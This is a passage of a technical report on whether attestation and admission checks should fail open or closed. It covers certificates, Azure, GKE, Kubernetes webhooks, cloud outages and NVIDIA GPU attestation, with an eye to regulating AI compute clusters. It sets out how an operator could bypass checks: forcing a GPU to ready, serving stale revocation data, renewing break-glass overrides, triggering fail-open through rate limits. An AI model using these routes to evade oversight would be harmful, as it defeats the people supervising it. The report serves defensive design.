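*6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) announced that Let's Encrypt had made 160-hour certificates available to all its users on 15 January 2026. Industry rules exempt short-lived certificates from revocation, and since March 2026 they have defined these as certificates that last no more than seven days, or 168 hours. A post in the Let's Encrypt forum thread *Questions regarding "Announcing Six Day and IP Address Certificate Options in 2025"* explains that the eight-hour gap allows for mistakes in date arithmetic.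 Let's Encrypt had once issued 90-day certificates that lasted a second too long.

A thief can therefore use a stolen key for up to 160 hours. That is close to the week that a typical OCSP answer stays valid, so Must-Staple would have given about the same protection against a thief who replayed an old answer. But browsers already enforce expiry using only a clock, so it works even if an attacker blocks every message to the authority.

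Most sites do not use these certificates yet. They are optional, and McPherrin wrote that Let's Encrypt had no plan to make them the default because some users have not fully automated renewal. In July 2026 the vast majority of its certificates still lasted 90 days, according to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. The default lifetime is due to fall to 64 days in February 2027 and 45 days in February 2028. The industry-wide limit became 200 days in March 2026, and Encryption Consulting lists further cuts to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

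### When the issuer stops

The web has moved towards a system that fails closed after a delay. Under soft-fail, sites kept working however long a responder was down, but sites with short-lived certificates keep working only until those certificates expire, after which browsers show a warning in place of the page.

How long sites stay up after their certificate issuer stops depends on when they renew. A 160-hour certificate renewed at half its life has 80 hours left when renewal is due. If the issuer stops at that moment, the site can stay up for another 80 hours. If renewals are evenly spread, the certificates in use have between 80 and 160 hours left when the outage begins, so no site goes down before hour 80, half are down by hour 120, and all are down by hour 160.

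Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* suggests renewing about two thirds of the way through a certificate's life, which leaves a smaller margin:

| Certificate lifetime | Renewal due after | Outage that every site survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 days | 60 days | 30 days |
| 64 days | 43 days | 21 days |
| 45 days | 30 days | 15 days |
| 160 hours | 107 hours | 53 hours |
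| 160 hours, renewed at half its life | 80 hours | 80 hours |

Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates on 8 May 2026 because of a mistake in how it had introduced two new root certificates. Older devices do not recognise a new root, so an established root signs it as well, which is known as cross-signing. Since June 2025, industry policy had required cross-signed certificates like these to include a field for their use with web servers. Let's Encrypt had issued its own without the field in September 2025, according to its *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026).

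Let's Encrypt staff deliberately stopped issuance at 18:37 UTC after learning of a possible violation. They resumed at 21:03, after switching back to the older roots, according to the copy of the status page in Pingoru's *Stopping Issuance for Potential Incident* (2026). Revocation kept working, and websites did not lose their certificates, although Let's Encrypt advised users of two optional certificate types, including the 160-hour one, to renew.

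The halt lasted two hours and 26 minutes, about 3% of the 80-hour margin. A site with working renewal software had plenty of time to try again, but a new site with no certificate had no margin. The hosting company MODX Cloud told customers in its notice *Let's Encrypt Suspends Issuance* (2026) that they could not add or renew certificates during the halt, but that automatic renewals would keep retrying.

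Such halts are not unusual. In September 2024, Let's Encrypt's *2024.09.27 No Meaningful Subject Distinguished Name* (2024) described a 19-minute stop while staff corrected a policy document that contradicted itself. The status page of Google Trust Services, Google's certificate authority, records an incident that halted issuance in February 2026. Let's Encrypt's issuing service ran in a degraded state for about 34 hours from 3 June 2026, according to Pingoru's *Let's Encrypt Outage History*. A complete stop of that length would have used up more than 40% of the 80-hour margin.

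The delay also makes a deliberate outage harder to exploit. Under hard-fail with live checks, an attacker who flooded a responder could have cut off sites within minutes for browsers without a stored answer. To take down established sites that renew 160-hour certificates at half-life, the attacker would have to stop issuance for more than three days, while the authority's staff worked to restore it. An attacker who blocked only one site's renewals would have to keep the block up for as long, and the site's owner could use the time to find another connection or another authority.

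Sites often go down because their own certificate renewals fail. Encryption Consulting reports that 37.5% of organisations in a survey by DigiCert, a company that sells certificates, traced an outage to an expired certificate. With shorter certificate lifetimes, such organisations have to renew more often and have less time to notice a failed renewal.

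## What do cloud fleets do when an admission check cannot run?

Cloud companies face a decision similar to the one browser makers faced, but about their own machines and software rather than other people's websites. They run automatic checks before a server joins the fleet or a program starts, and sometimes a check returns no result. Microsoft and Google have each documented such a check, and their designs handle a missing result in opposite ways.

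### Azure: credentials only after a pass

Azure, Microsoft's cloud, requires each physical server, or host, to attest before it can handle customers' data. Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation* explains that every host has a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records what the host loads as it starts. Software can read the chip's registers but can change them only by adding a measurement. The chip then replaces the old value with a hash of that value and the new measurement, so malware that loads during startup cannot later erase the record of its loading.

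The host sends its startup log to the Host Attestation Service, which compares the log with a policy. Among other things, debugging tools must be off, and the host must accept only software with approved signatures during startup. A host that passes receives credentials, which it needs to get any further permissions in the fleet. The service seals the credentials to the measurements in the host's chip, so they cannot be used on another machine, or on the same host after someone changes its startup software.

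This design fails closed without a separate rule for outages, because an unchecked host has no credentials and cannot join. If a host fails the check, Azure blocks all communication with it and opens an incident. The host can rejoin only after staff work out what went wrong.

Each Azure cluster has its own copy of the service in a locked-down environment, so a broken copy should affect only its own cluster, and a network fault elsewhere should have little effect. Separate copies help less if they all receive the same faulty update, as happened with a different kind of check at Google in June 2025.

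Microsoft does not describe what happens when the attestation service is down. New hosts presumably have to wait. The effect on running hosts depends on how long their credentials last and how often they must attest again, but Microsoft gives neither figure. It also does not say whether a host that gets no response is treated as having failed attestation. If so, a single outage could trigger an investigation of every host that tried to attest.

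Microsoft gives more detail about the Host Guardian Service, a similar product that companies run in their own data centres. A company can encrypt a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a physical host, so that only an approved host can start it. The host attests to the service and receives the key. *Branch office considerations* offers two remedies for branch offices that may lose contact with the service because of a bad connection. The company can set up a second server for hosts to contact if the first does not respond. It can also turn on an offline mode, in which the host stores an encrypted copy of the key and uses it while the service is unreachable.

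The stored key works only while the host's security configuration stays the same. If someone disables secure boot, for example, the host has to attest again before it can start the virtual machine, so cutting the connection does not help a person run the machine on an altered host. Disconnecting could help them keep using a configuration the company once approved but no longer trusts, since the host would presumably not receive the updated policy. Microsoft leaves offline mode off by default.

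### Google: run the image and log it

Google's Binary Authorization checks software instead of machines. The software is packaged as a container image, which holds a program and the files it needs. Kubernetes runs containers across a cluster of machines, in small groups called Pods, and Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE) is Google's hosted version. Whenever someone creates or updates a Pod, GKE sends a request to Binary Authorization to check whether the customer's policy allows the image. The policy can require an attestation, which here means a signed statement about the image, for example that it passed the company's tests.

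If GKE cannot reach Binary Authorization, or gets an error back, it runs the image and writes a log entry. Google Cloud explains this as a trade-off between reliability and security. Kubernetes creates many Pods automatically, for example to replace ones that have crashed. If GKE failed closed, it could not replace them during a Binary Authorization outage. The remaining Pods would have to handle the extra traffic, and some might crash too. The whole application could go down even though nobody had tried to deploy anything new.

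The same policy creates a way around the check. Google limits how many requests each user can send to Binary Authorization per minute, and GKE also fails open when a user exceeds the limit. Google warns customers testing the system that GKE will eventually admit a forbidden image if they deploy it repeatedly in quick succession. An attacker with permission to deploy images could do this on purpose. Langley's objection to soft-fail in browsers applies here too, because the attacker needs no access beyond what the attack already requires.

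An attacker whose image ran without being checked would still leave a trace in the logs. Google Cloud's *View audit logs for GKE* describes separate log entries for images that the policy blocked, images that ran because the check was unavailable, images that ran under an emergency override, and images that broke the rules during a trial run of a policy. When the check was unavailable, Google describes the verification result as unknown. A customer can search for these entries and check the images afterwards, but by then a malicious program may already have copied data out of the cluster.

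### Kubernetes: Fail or Ignore

The owner of a Kubernetes cluster can add other checks and choose whether each one fails open or fails closed. Every request to change the cluster goes to its API server, which can forward the request to a webhook, a separate program that approves, rejects or edits it. For example, a webhook might reject any request to run a program with administrator rights.

Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* defines a failurePolicy setting for when a webhook returns an error or does not answer in time. The API server rejects the request if the policy is Fail, and lets it continue without the check if the policy is Ignore. The default is Fail, with a time limit of ten seconds that can be set anywhere from one to 30. The API server also counts rejections by cause, so an administrator can tell whether a webhook refused a request or never answered.

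*Securing Admission Controllers* (2022), by the Kubernetes security group, gives the case for Fail. If a check fails open, an attacker can bypass it by disabling it, perhaps by flooding it with requests. But under Fail, a webhook outage blocks every deployment. The group suggests using Fail for critical checks and Ignore for the rest.

Styra, which makes software for enforcing policies on Kubernetes clusters, bases the choice instead on how much a check covers. Its *Fail Open Mitigation* recommends Ignore for any webhook that applies to everything in the cluster. Administrators first fix every existing policy violation so that any new one triggers an alert. After an outage, they find any violations that got in and deal with them by hand.

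Styra sells the monitoring that this approach requires, but its advice also has a good technical reason behind it. If a fault in the cluster's network cuts the API server off from the webhook, the network software may need to make changes to repair itself. Under Fail, the API server would reject those changes because the webhook cannot approve them. Styra's instructions for this situation therefore begin with removing the webhook.

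Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* warns of similar loops. If two webhooks check each other's Pods and both go down, neither can restart, because each needs the other's approval. The usual solution is to exempt the webhooks and the cluster's core components from checking. A Cisco article adds that a failed webhook can bring down an application that was running normally. When Kubernetes moves one of the application's Pods to a different machine, the API server treats the move as a new request and rejects it.

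The Kubernetes guidance also describes a way to fail open safely in some cases. A webhook that edits requests, for example by adding a missing security setting, can use Ignore as long as a second check examines the final version of each request. If the webhook is down, requests that already have the setting go through and the second check rejects the others. The second check can be a simple rule that runs inside the API server, so it does not depend on another program being available.

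Many clusters probably mix policies, because suppliers do not always keep the default. Version 2.13 of KEDA, an add-on that adjusts the number of Pods to match demand, used Ignore for its checks, according to KEDA's *Admission Webhooks*. An owner who wanted those checks to be mandatory had to change the setting.

### Break-glass overrides

A break-glass override lets someone bypass a check in an emergency. In Binary Authorization, the user adds a label to a Pod's description, and GKE then runs the image even if the policy forbids it. Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* explains that GKE logs every use of the label, even if the image would have passed the check. The procedure does not include approval by a second person, so the log is the main safeguard against misuse.

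In a stricter example from the Kubernetes reference, the owner gives certain users a "breakglass" permission, and the API server skips a webhook when one of them makes a request. The API server checks the permission before it contacts the webhook, so the override works even when the webhook is down. As written, though, the example skips the webhook for all of those users' requests, even when there is no emergency.

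An override like this makes failing closed more tolerable because staff can still make urgent changes during an outage. It helps less with automatic work. If Kubernetes needs to replace 500 Pods overnight, someone has to notice the problem and arrange for all the replacements to bypass the check.

### What blocking has cost

Google's Service Control checks requests to Google's cloud services, for example to see whether a customer has exceeded a usage limit. On 12 June 2025 it crashed worldwide. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from an affected customer, reproduces Google's incident report.

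Google had added a new usage check to Service Control two weeks earlier. Engineers released the code one region at a time, but it did not run during the release because no policy used it yet. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, someone added a policy that used the check, with some fields accidentally left blank. Google's database copied the policy to every region within seconds. The new code could not handle blank fields, so Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

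The outage affected companies including OpenAI and Shopify, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*. Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and turned off the faulty code everywhere within 40, but the largest regions took much longer to recover. Google's official end time, as given in ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), was about three hours after the crashes began.

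ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet services, also noticed that some customer requests timed out while others returned a permission-denied error. Spotify's requests got permission-denied errors throughout the outage. ThousandEyes concluded that some copies of Service Control had kept running and treated the blank fields as a denial. If so, those customers were refused permission when Service Control could not determine whether they had it.

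Google promised to divide Service Control into separate parts that fail open, so that it could keep serving requests when one of its checks broke. *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough* (Congdon, 2025), a software engineer's commentary on the outage, endorses this plan. Failing open makes sense for usage limits, since a customer who exceeds a limit for an hour does little harm. It would be much more dangerous for permissions, because one customer might be able to read another's data. Google's report does not specify which checks would fail open.

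Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025 also began with a faulty file. Its bot-detection system uses a file of traits to score how likely each visit to a website is to be automated (Cloudflare, 2025). A change to database permissions made the query that builds the file return duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 traits, but the duplicates pushed it past the software's limit of 200. The software then crashed and took down the proxy, the program that passes traffic between visitors and websites.

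The company was moving customers to a new version of the proxy at the time. The new version returned an error page for every visit that needed a bot score. The old version kept working but, like the software at Google, turned a missing answer into a bad one. It gave every visitor a score of zero, which websites' rules treated as a sign of a bot. Sites that blocked bots therefore turned away real people, while sites that did not use the scores were unaffected.

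In the Google and Cloudflare outages, the programmers had not planned for bad data, and the resulting crashes stopped traffic. Neither company seems to have decided that these checks should fail closed. The outages are evidence of how much disruption blocking traffic can cause, but not that a deliberate fail-closed policy would cause as much, because engineers who expect a check to block traffic when it breaks can give it backups and test what happens.

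By 2026, Cloudflare had reviewed the products that handle its customers' traffic and made failing stale, which means continuing to use the last good version, the first choice. When that isn't possible, a product fails open or closed, depending on the case. The company also began to release configuration changes gradually and reverse them automatically if something goes wrong, so a bad file should reach only a small share of traffic. Cloudflare updates its bot-detection file often, so an old version may miss new kinds of bots, but that does much less harm than the November outage did. Reusing an old decision to trust a machine can be much more dangerous if someone has tampered with the machine since.

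In at least one case, Google kept refusing requests while a safety check was short of capacity. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change reduced the capacity of the safety-filtering service used by all its Gemini AI models. Google Cloud reported that customers received errors for an hour and 58 minutes. It did not report whether any requests got through unfiltered, but the errors suggest that requests normally failed when the filter was unavailable.

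### Why recovery takes longer than the repair

When a service that checks many machines comes back, the machines may all contact it at once. Something similar happened in Google's largest regions in June 2025, when restarting copies of Service Control all read from the same database and overloaded it. Google had not programmed them to wait for random, increasing periods between attempts, which would have spread out the load. Engineers had to limit how quickly the copies restarted.

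Amazon Web Services (AWS) had a worse surge in October 2025. Its EC2 service rents out virtual machines that run on AWS's physical servers. A management system holds a temporary lease on each server and renews it by contacting the server every few minutes. The lease is meant to track the server's condition, not verify its security, but its effect resembles an admission check because AWS does not start new virtual machines on a server without a lease. Virtual machines already running there continue.

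According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a database fault just before midnight on 19 October stopped the contacts that kept leases active, and leases across AWS's Northern Virginia region slowly began to lapse. When the database returned, the management system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that leases timed out before it could finish setting them up, and each went back in the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system to clear the queues.

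| Outage | Time until engineers fixed the original fault | What slowed recovery | Time until full recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, June 2025 | 40 minutes | Restarting programs overloaded a database | About 3 hours |
| AWS EC2, October 2025 | 2 hours 37 minutes | Lease renewals and then network updates piled up | 14 hours |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | About 3 hours | A backlog of logins overloaded the customer dashboard, and some services needed restarting | 5 hours 38 minutes |

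The EC2 machines that were already running stayed healthy, but not every service that used them kept working. Machines in Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, must regularly renew their credentials. When some could not, Redshift automatically tried to replace them with new machines, which EC2 could not start. The affected clusters stopped answering queries, and AWS did not finish restoring them until more than a day after the database had recovered. An attestation system could cause a similar outage if it allowed machines to keep running but removed those whose results had expired.

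The AWS outage also exposed a gap in a fail-open rule. AWS's support website looks up information about each customer's account, and it was designed to skip this step if the lookup failed. During the outage, the lookup returned invalid answers instead of failing. The site accepted them and blocked legitimate customers for almost three hours.

### Locked out of the repair tools

A failed check can also delay its own repair. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own security products, some of which stopped working during an outage in November 2025. In *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare acknowledged that its security systems kept staff from tools they needed during that outage and a shorter one on 5 December. Some internal systems also depended on each other in a circle, so the failure of one made it harder to fix the next.

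Cloudflare's customers had a similar problem. The login page for Cloudflare's dashboard uses Turnstile, the company's test for whether a visitor is human. Because Turnstile was down, customers who were not already logged in could not change their settings or route traffic away from Cloudflare.

Cloudflare had break-glass procedures before the outages, but only a handful of people could use them and they gave access to few tools. By 2026 it had created backup ways to authorise staff for 18 important services. More than 200 employees practised using them in a drill on 7 April. The backups have to be secure too, since an attacker who could cause an outage might otherwise use them to get in.

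Outages can also disable the systems that report them. Google could not post its first public notice until about an hour after Service Control crashed, because its status page was also down. Some customers ran their monitoring on Google's cloud and received no warning. A fail-open policy that relies on logs and alerts has the same weakness if those run on the system that failed.

Missing information makes it harder to tell an accident from an attack. Cloudflare's database produced a new bot-detection file every five minutes, and at first only some of the files were faulty, so the network repeatedly failed and recovered. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when the company's status page, which a separate provider hosted, coincidentally went down at the same time. Although they had access to all of Cloudflare's systems, they took about two hours to become confident that the file was responsible.

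### Why operators often prefer to fail open

Downtime immediately loses an operator business and angers its customers. The harm from admitting a bad program is less certain and may take months to appear. Incident reports make this difference look larger than it is. When a failed check stops a service, millions of people may notice, and the company has to explain what happened. If an unauthorised image gets in while Binary Authorization is down, the only record may be a log entry that nobody reads. So although the published outages show that blocking does considerable harm, we can't conclude from them that it does more harm than failing open.

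Operators also usually have no reason to disable their own checks. A company that uses Binary Authorization on its own cluster wants to catch mistakes by its staff and programs planted by intruders. When the check goes down, the most likely cause is an ordinary fault, and the company can investigate anything that ran unchecked. Failing open is then reasonable, provided that someone reads the logs.

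Cloud companies are often stricter when a check protects them or their customers from someone else. Azure does not trust a host until it has attested, because someone may have misconfigured it at the factory or tampered with it in the data centre. During the November outage, Cloudflare Access, which controls logins to companies' internal applications, blocked everyone it could not authenticate, although people already logged in could continue. In an AI cluster under a regulator's supervision, the operator would still lose money during downtime, but the check would be guarding against the operator itself, so the operator's preference for failing open would be a poor guide for the regulator.

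## What happens to GPU attestation when a vendor service is unreachable?

Microsoft and Google run their own admission checks, but anyone who wants to check an NVIDIA GPU also depends on NVIDIA. One use of GPU attestation is confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from the company that owns the machines. The customer rents a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts, and connects it to a GPU running in confidential mode. Before loading anything valuable, such as the weights of a private AI model, the customer wants proof that the GPU is genuine and runs NVIDIA-approved firmware.

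### One GPU, three services

NVIDIA runs three online services for attestation. The Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) verifies a GPU's evidence and returns a signed result. The RIM service supplies reference values in signed files called reference integrity manifests. The third service uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to report whether NVIDIA has revoked a certificate.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced how a verifier inside a confidential virtual machine checks an H100 GPU:

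1. The verifier collects five certificates, two from the GPU and three from its driver. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy in case someone has tampered with the driver.
2. It checks the signatures and asks the OCSP service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It requests a signed report from the GPU. The report contains 64 measurement records and identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU.
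4. It downloads the reference files for those two versions from the RIM service, then checks their signatures and certificates.
5. It compares the measurements with the reference values.

Steps 2 and 4 need a connection to NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* explains that the reference files have their own certificates, so step 4 also involves more OCSP requests.

NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes local verification as comparing the values locally while still using the RIM and OCSP services. The verifier can store the root certificate ahead of time, but the customer's next driver and NVIDIA's future certificate revocations are not known in advance. In the remote option, which NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends for security and simplicity, the customer's software only collects the evidence and NRAS does the rest. This option requires NRAS, RIM and OCSP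 to all be working.

GPU certificates can also last much longer than website certificates. Intel (2026) publishes a sample result from its verification service, Trust Authority, in which the GPU's certificate chain expires on 31 December 9999. Such a certificate effectively never expires, so NVIDIA can invalidate it only by revoking it. If someone extracted a GPU's signing key, they could sign false reports, and a verifier that skipped the OCSP check would accept them indefinitely.

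### What the software returns

According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, the company's tools retry after a network error. If the problem continues, they abandon the verification and return an error code rather than a pass.

NRAS returns an error code with an empty set of claims. NVIDIA lists separate codes for several problems with collateral:

| Code | What happened |
| --- | --- |
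| 5001 | NRAS could not complete an OCSP request |
| 5002 | The OCSP service reported that the certificate was revoked |
| 5003 | The OCSP service answered "unknown" |
| 5008 | NRAS could not download a reference file |
| 5009 | The RIM service did not have the reference file |

A relying party can therefore distinguish an outage from a revoked certificate. Code 5009 is harder to interpret because the customer may have installed an unsupported driver or NVIDIA may not have published the file yet. NVIDIA's older command-line verifier uses the same message, "Could not fetch the rim file", for both a missing file and a network fault.

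NVIDIA's software development kit returns a list of claims, some of which record whether the verifier could fetch each reference file and whether the OCSP status was good, revoked or unknown. The overall result, however, can only be true or false, with no equivalent of the "None" tier in the AR4SI draft. Intel describes this field as the main one to check in a policy. A relying party that checks only this field would presumably treat a missing reference file the same way as altered firmware.

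The claims include a warning only when NVIDIA has put a certificate on hold, a form of revocation that the issuer can reverse. NVIDIA's *Usage* describes a setting that lets verification continue when a reference file's certificate is on hold. That setting does not cover cases where the revocation check gets no response, and none of the documented settings turns off the check.

By default, the verifier puts a nonce in each OCSP request and checks that the response contains it, which lets it detect replayed responses. A user can turn off the nonce and change the address of the OCSP service. An operator who did both could keep sending the verifier a "good" response issued before a certificate was revoked, until that response expired. The operator could not forge a new response, because the verifier also checks the signature.

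### Who marks the GPU as ready

A GPU in confidential-computing mode does not accept work until a user or program marks it as ready. NVIDIA explains that its current software kit does not do this automatically after attestation, so the user or the program managing the machines must run a separate command. According to NVIDIA's *Installation*, the older verifier can set the ready state based on the attestation result, but only if the user runs it with administrator rights. Google Cloud tells customers to run the separate command after every reboot.

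An outage therefore leaves a newly started GPU idle unless someone marks it as ready anyway. The command for this apparently works whether or not the GPU has passed attestation, and Gu and colleagues describe this step as the user's choice. That is reasonable in confidential computing because the user's own data is at risk. In a cluster under a regulator's supervision, the operator might have administrator rights and could use the same command to skip the check. To prevent this, the regulator would need to control something else the GPU's work depends on, such as the key to an encrypted model.

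Confidential computing also relies on the customer being able to withhold data when attestation is blocked. Gu and colleagues note that the technology does not guarantee availability, so whoever controls the host can interrupt service at will. A host owner who blocks attestation to steal a customer's model gains nothing if the customer refuses to send it. But an operator running its own model already has the data and may need nothing from the party asking for attestation.

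NVIDIA does not describe the ready state as expiring after a set time, so an outage probably has no effect on GPUs that are already working. Someone could mark a GPU as ready in January and still be using it in June without another check.

A regulator could not easily use the ready state as a dead man's switch either. NVIDIA (2025) warns that if someone turns it off after attestation, the driver fails to load and the only fix is to reset the whole virtual machine. Even a short verifier outage would then require a reset, and the operator would lose any unsaved work.

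### What local copies remove

Customers can reduce their dependence on NVIDIA by storing collateral or running a verifier themselves, but most arrangements still need at least one live service.

| Arrangement | Live services needed |
| --- | --- |
| NRAS | NRAS, RIM and OCSP |
| NVIDIA's local verifier | RIM and OCSP |
| Local verifier with stored reference files | OCSP |
| Local verifier with stored reference files and OCSP answers | None until an OCSP answer expires |
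| Intel Trust Authority | Intel's service, NRAS, RIM and OCSP |
| Intel Trust Authority with its local GPU verifier | Intel's service, RIM and OCSP |
| NVIDIA's Trust Outpost | None while its copies are current |

Reference files are the easiest to store because the correct measurements for a driver version do not change. NVIDIA's *Configuration Guide* shows how to keep the files in a local folder. In Intel's sample result, the certificates for the two reference files expire in late 2027, so copies of those files should remain usable until then unless NVIDIA revokes the certificates.

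OCSP answers are harder to store because a certificate's status can change. NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* describes a cache that keeps each answer for a user-chosen time, but never past the time when the OCSP service expects to have a newer one. The cache therefore covers only outages that end before the stored answers expire.

Intel Trust Authority can check a confidential virtual machine and its GPUs together, verifying the processor's evidence itself and forwarding the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). If NRAS is down, Intel returns an error and no result, even if the processor's evidence was good. If NRAS is slow, the nonce may expire before the check finishes, so Intel advises customers to have their software retry. Intel's optional local verifier removes the call to NRAS but still needs NVIDIA's reference files and certificate status. Intel is still working on how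 this verifier handles errors.

Customers can run NVIDIA's Trust Outpost on their own premises, where it stores reference files and OCSP data. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* recommends it for large deployments and for air-gapped systems, which have no connection to the internet. Trust Outpost removes the need for a live connection at each check, but the customer still has to bring in new data. The customer also needs an agreement with NVIDIA, and *Trust Outpost (Optional)* lists a subscription and a service key among the requirements.

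Whoever controls the cache also controls how old its contents are. In *Enclave key generation + OIDC discovery for NRAS*, a feature request to NVIDIA, a user wanted to avoid calling NRAS every time a program started but found no recommended schedule for refreshing local data. The user also asked who should control the cache, since an attacker could keep serving an old revocation list. In a regulated cluster, an operator that ran the cache could delay news of a revocation by not updating the cache, so the regulator would need to run it or set a maximum age for its contents.

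### Accounts, limits and outages

Access to NVIDIA's services also depends on a commercial relationship. NVIDIA announced that from 15 August 2025 all three services would require API keys, which identify a customer's account. It planned to offer free access for research and development and paid access for commercial use. Requests without a valid key would face a rate limit that significantly reduced performance. According to Intel's documentation from June 2026, NRAS does not guarantee availability to customers who do not supply a key.

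Attestation could therefore stop because a subscription lapsed or NVIDIA closed an account, even if every server was working. A regulator would see the same missing result as in a technical outage. A rate limit could also cause an outage after an ordinary restart. If a cluster of 10,000 GPUs restarted after a power cut and used local verification, it would need tens of thousands of OCSP responses, because each GPU requires several.

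NVIDIA's *Releases* records that on 5 August 2025 the OCSP service changed the format in which software must send its key. Older software was not compatible with the new format, so users of NVIDIA's nvTrust tools needed version 2.6.2 or later.

The services' own record of outages is thin. NVIDIA's status page lists NRAS, RIM and OCSP separately from the rest of NGC, the cloud platform where customers manage their keys. Two NGC incidents in 2026 lasted a little over an hour each:

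- On 17 February, the core services had a critical incident for 66 minutes, according to Pingoru's *NVIDIA NGC incident* (2026).
- On 27 April, the core services and the software catalogue had problems for 70 minutes, according to NVIDIA's *Issues with Core & Catalog service* (2026).

Neither notice lists the attestation services as affected. A customer might still have been unable to create or replace a key during these incidents, and a status page may not show short faults.

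NVIDIA's general agreement for cloud services excludes outages shorter than 15 minutes from its availability figures and sets a target of resolving critical problems within 24 hours of classifying them as critical. If these terms apply to attestation, a customer whose cached OCSP responses expire within a day could run out of valid data before NVIDIA misses its target.

### The processor's half of the check

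NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode works only with a confidential virtual machine on a suitable processor, such as one from Intel or AMD. A complete attestation check therefore also needs the processor maker's collateral and working attestation software on the host.

The Policy Manager in Anjuna's confidential-computing software releases secrets to a program after the program's machine passes attestation. Each time, it checks the machine's AMD certificates against AMD's revocation list. Anjuna's *Attestation verification configuration* states that if the Policy Manager has no current list and cannot fetch one, attestation fails, so the program cannot get its secrets even if nothing is wrong with the machine. Anjuna's *Troubleshooting* lists separate errors for a missing list and an outdated one, so staff can distinguish these problems from a revoked certificate.

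By default, the Policy Manager trusts a stored list for 24 hours, or until AMD's deadline for a new list if that comes sooner. It downloads a replacement only when the old list expires. An AMD outage that starts just after a download may therefore do no harm for almost a day, while one that starts just before expiry can stop attestation within minutes. Anjuna could leave time for retries by downloading each new list before the old one expires, as websites do when they renew certificates early.

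Customers without a connection to AMD can load revocation lists by hand. Anjuna's *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment* explains that the Policy Manager rejects a list that lacks AMD's signature, has expired or is older than the one already stored. An operator therefore cannot undo a revocation by loading an earlier list, but can delay new revocations by keeping the current list until it expires. Anjuna's *Provisioning attestation certificates for offline verification* notes that the machine's own certificate needs replacing after every firmware update. Updating an offline machine can therefore also interrupt attestation.

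For emergencies, Anjuna provides a break-glass override that turns off the revocation check for up to 168 hours. The rest of the certificate check continues, and the software logs a warning at every attestation. An administrator can restart the 168 hours by entering the command again, and could keep the check off indefinitely by doing so every week. The logged warnings would be the only sign of this.

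Attestation can also fail before any evidence leaves the host. Intel's quoting service, which produces the signed evidence for the processor, must run on the same physical machine as the virtual machines it serves. Phala, which runs confidential virtual machines for customers, had an outage of this service on one of its servers. According to Phala's *2025-08-29 prod6 attestation generation failure* (2025), the service stopped working at 23:43 UTC on 29 August 2025, and Phala confirmed a full recovery at 03:05 the next morning.

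For those 201 minutes, none of the confidential virtual machines on the server could get an attestation, and no new ones could start. Phala does not report that the existing machines stopped running. It had no alarm for the quoting service and learned of the fault from a customer about 70 minutes after it began. Engineers took almost two more hours to find the cause, then fixed the fault by restarting the service.

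The log had indicated that certificate data for the host was missing. Phala's engineers later traced the fault to their own machine rather than the vendor's data. Its quoting service had sent malformed requests to the server that stores Intel's certificates and received a "not found" error in return. Anyone with administrator access to such a host could also stop the quoting service on purpose.

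## What can a designer choose between failing open and failing closed?

A fail-open or fail-closed policy takes effect as soon as a check gets no answer. Designers can soften its effect by accepting old results for longer, running extra verifiers, checking stored evidence after the outage, or limiting what an unchecked machine may do. Each design still needs a rule for outages that last too long, and each has weaknesses that a dishonest operator or an outside attacker could exploit.

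### Lifetimes and grace periods

The simplest design gives every attestation result a lifetime and then allows a grace period before anything stops. Suppose results last eight hours and the relying party allows another eight during an outage. A server that passes at 09:00, just before the verifier goes down, has a valid result until 17:00 and can keep working until 01:00. If someone alters its software at 09:01, the altered server can run for almost 16 hours. In general:

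unverified interval ≤ result lifetime + grace period

The interval is usually shorter because the next successful check ends it. The limit holds only if the lifetime starts when the server produces its evidence and nothing the server obtains with the result outlasts the result. If the server uses its result just before it expires to get a login credential valid for two days, other machines may trust the server for two more days. If the relying party checks servers only at admission, there is no limit.

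An honest operator also wants to know how long an outage its servers can survive. As with short-lived web certificates, that depends on how often they renew, because the last result may already be one full renewal interval old when the outage begins:

guaranteed survival time = result lifetime + grace period − renewal interval

If results last eight hours and the grace period is another eight, a server that renews every eight hours is guaranteed to survive an outage of only eight hours. A server that renews every hour is guaranteed to survive 15. Frequent renewal therefore helps honest operators without giving dishonest ones more time, although the verifier must do eight times as many checks. Once renewals are frequent, the only way to survive longer outages is to extend the lifetime or the grace period, which gives an altered server the same extra time as an honest one.

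Recent outages indicate how much time servers might need. Cooter (2026), in *Microsoft's Californian outage*, reports a five-hour disruption after someone accidentally removed network routes. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, lists several longer ones. The table applies three unverified intervals to these outages and to AWS's October 2025 outage, assuming hourly renewals.

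| Outage | Length | 8-hour interval | 16-hour interval | 32-hour interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft Azure, western US, July 2026 | 5 hours | Servers keep running | Servers keep running | Servers keep running |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | 6 hours | Servers keep running | Servers keep running | Servers keep running |
| Google Cloud, London, October 2026 | About 6 hours | Servers keep running | Servers keep running | Servers keep running |
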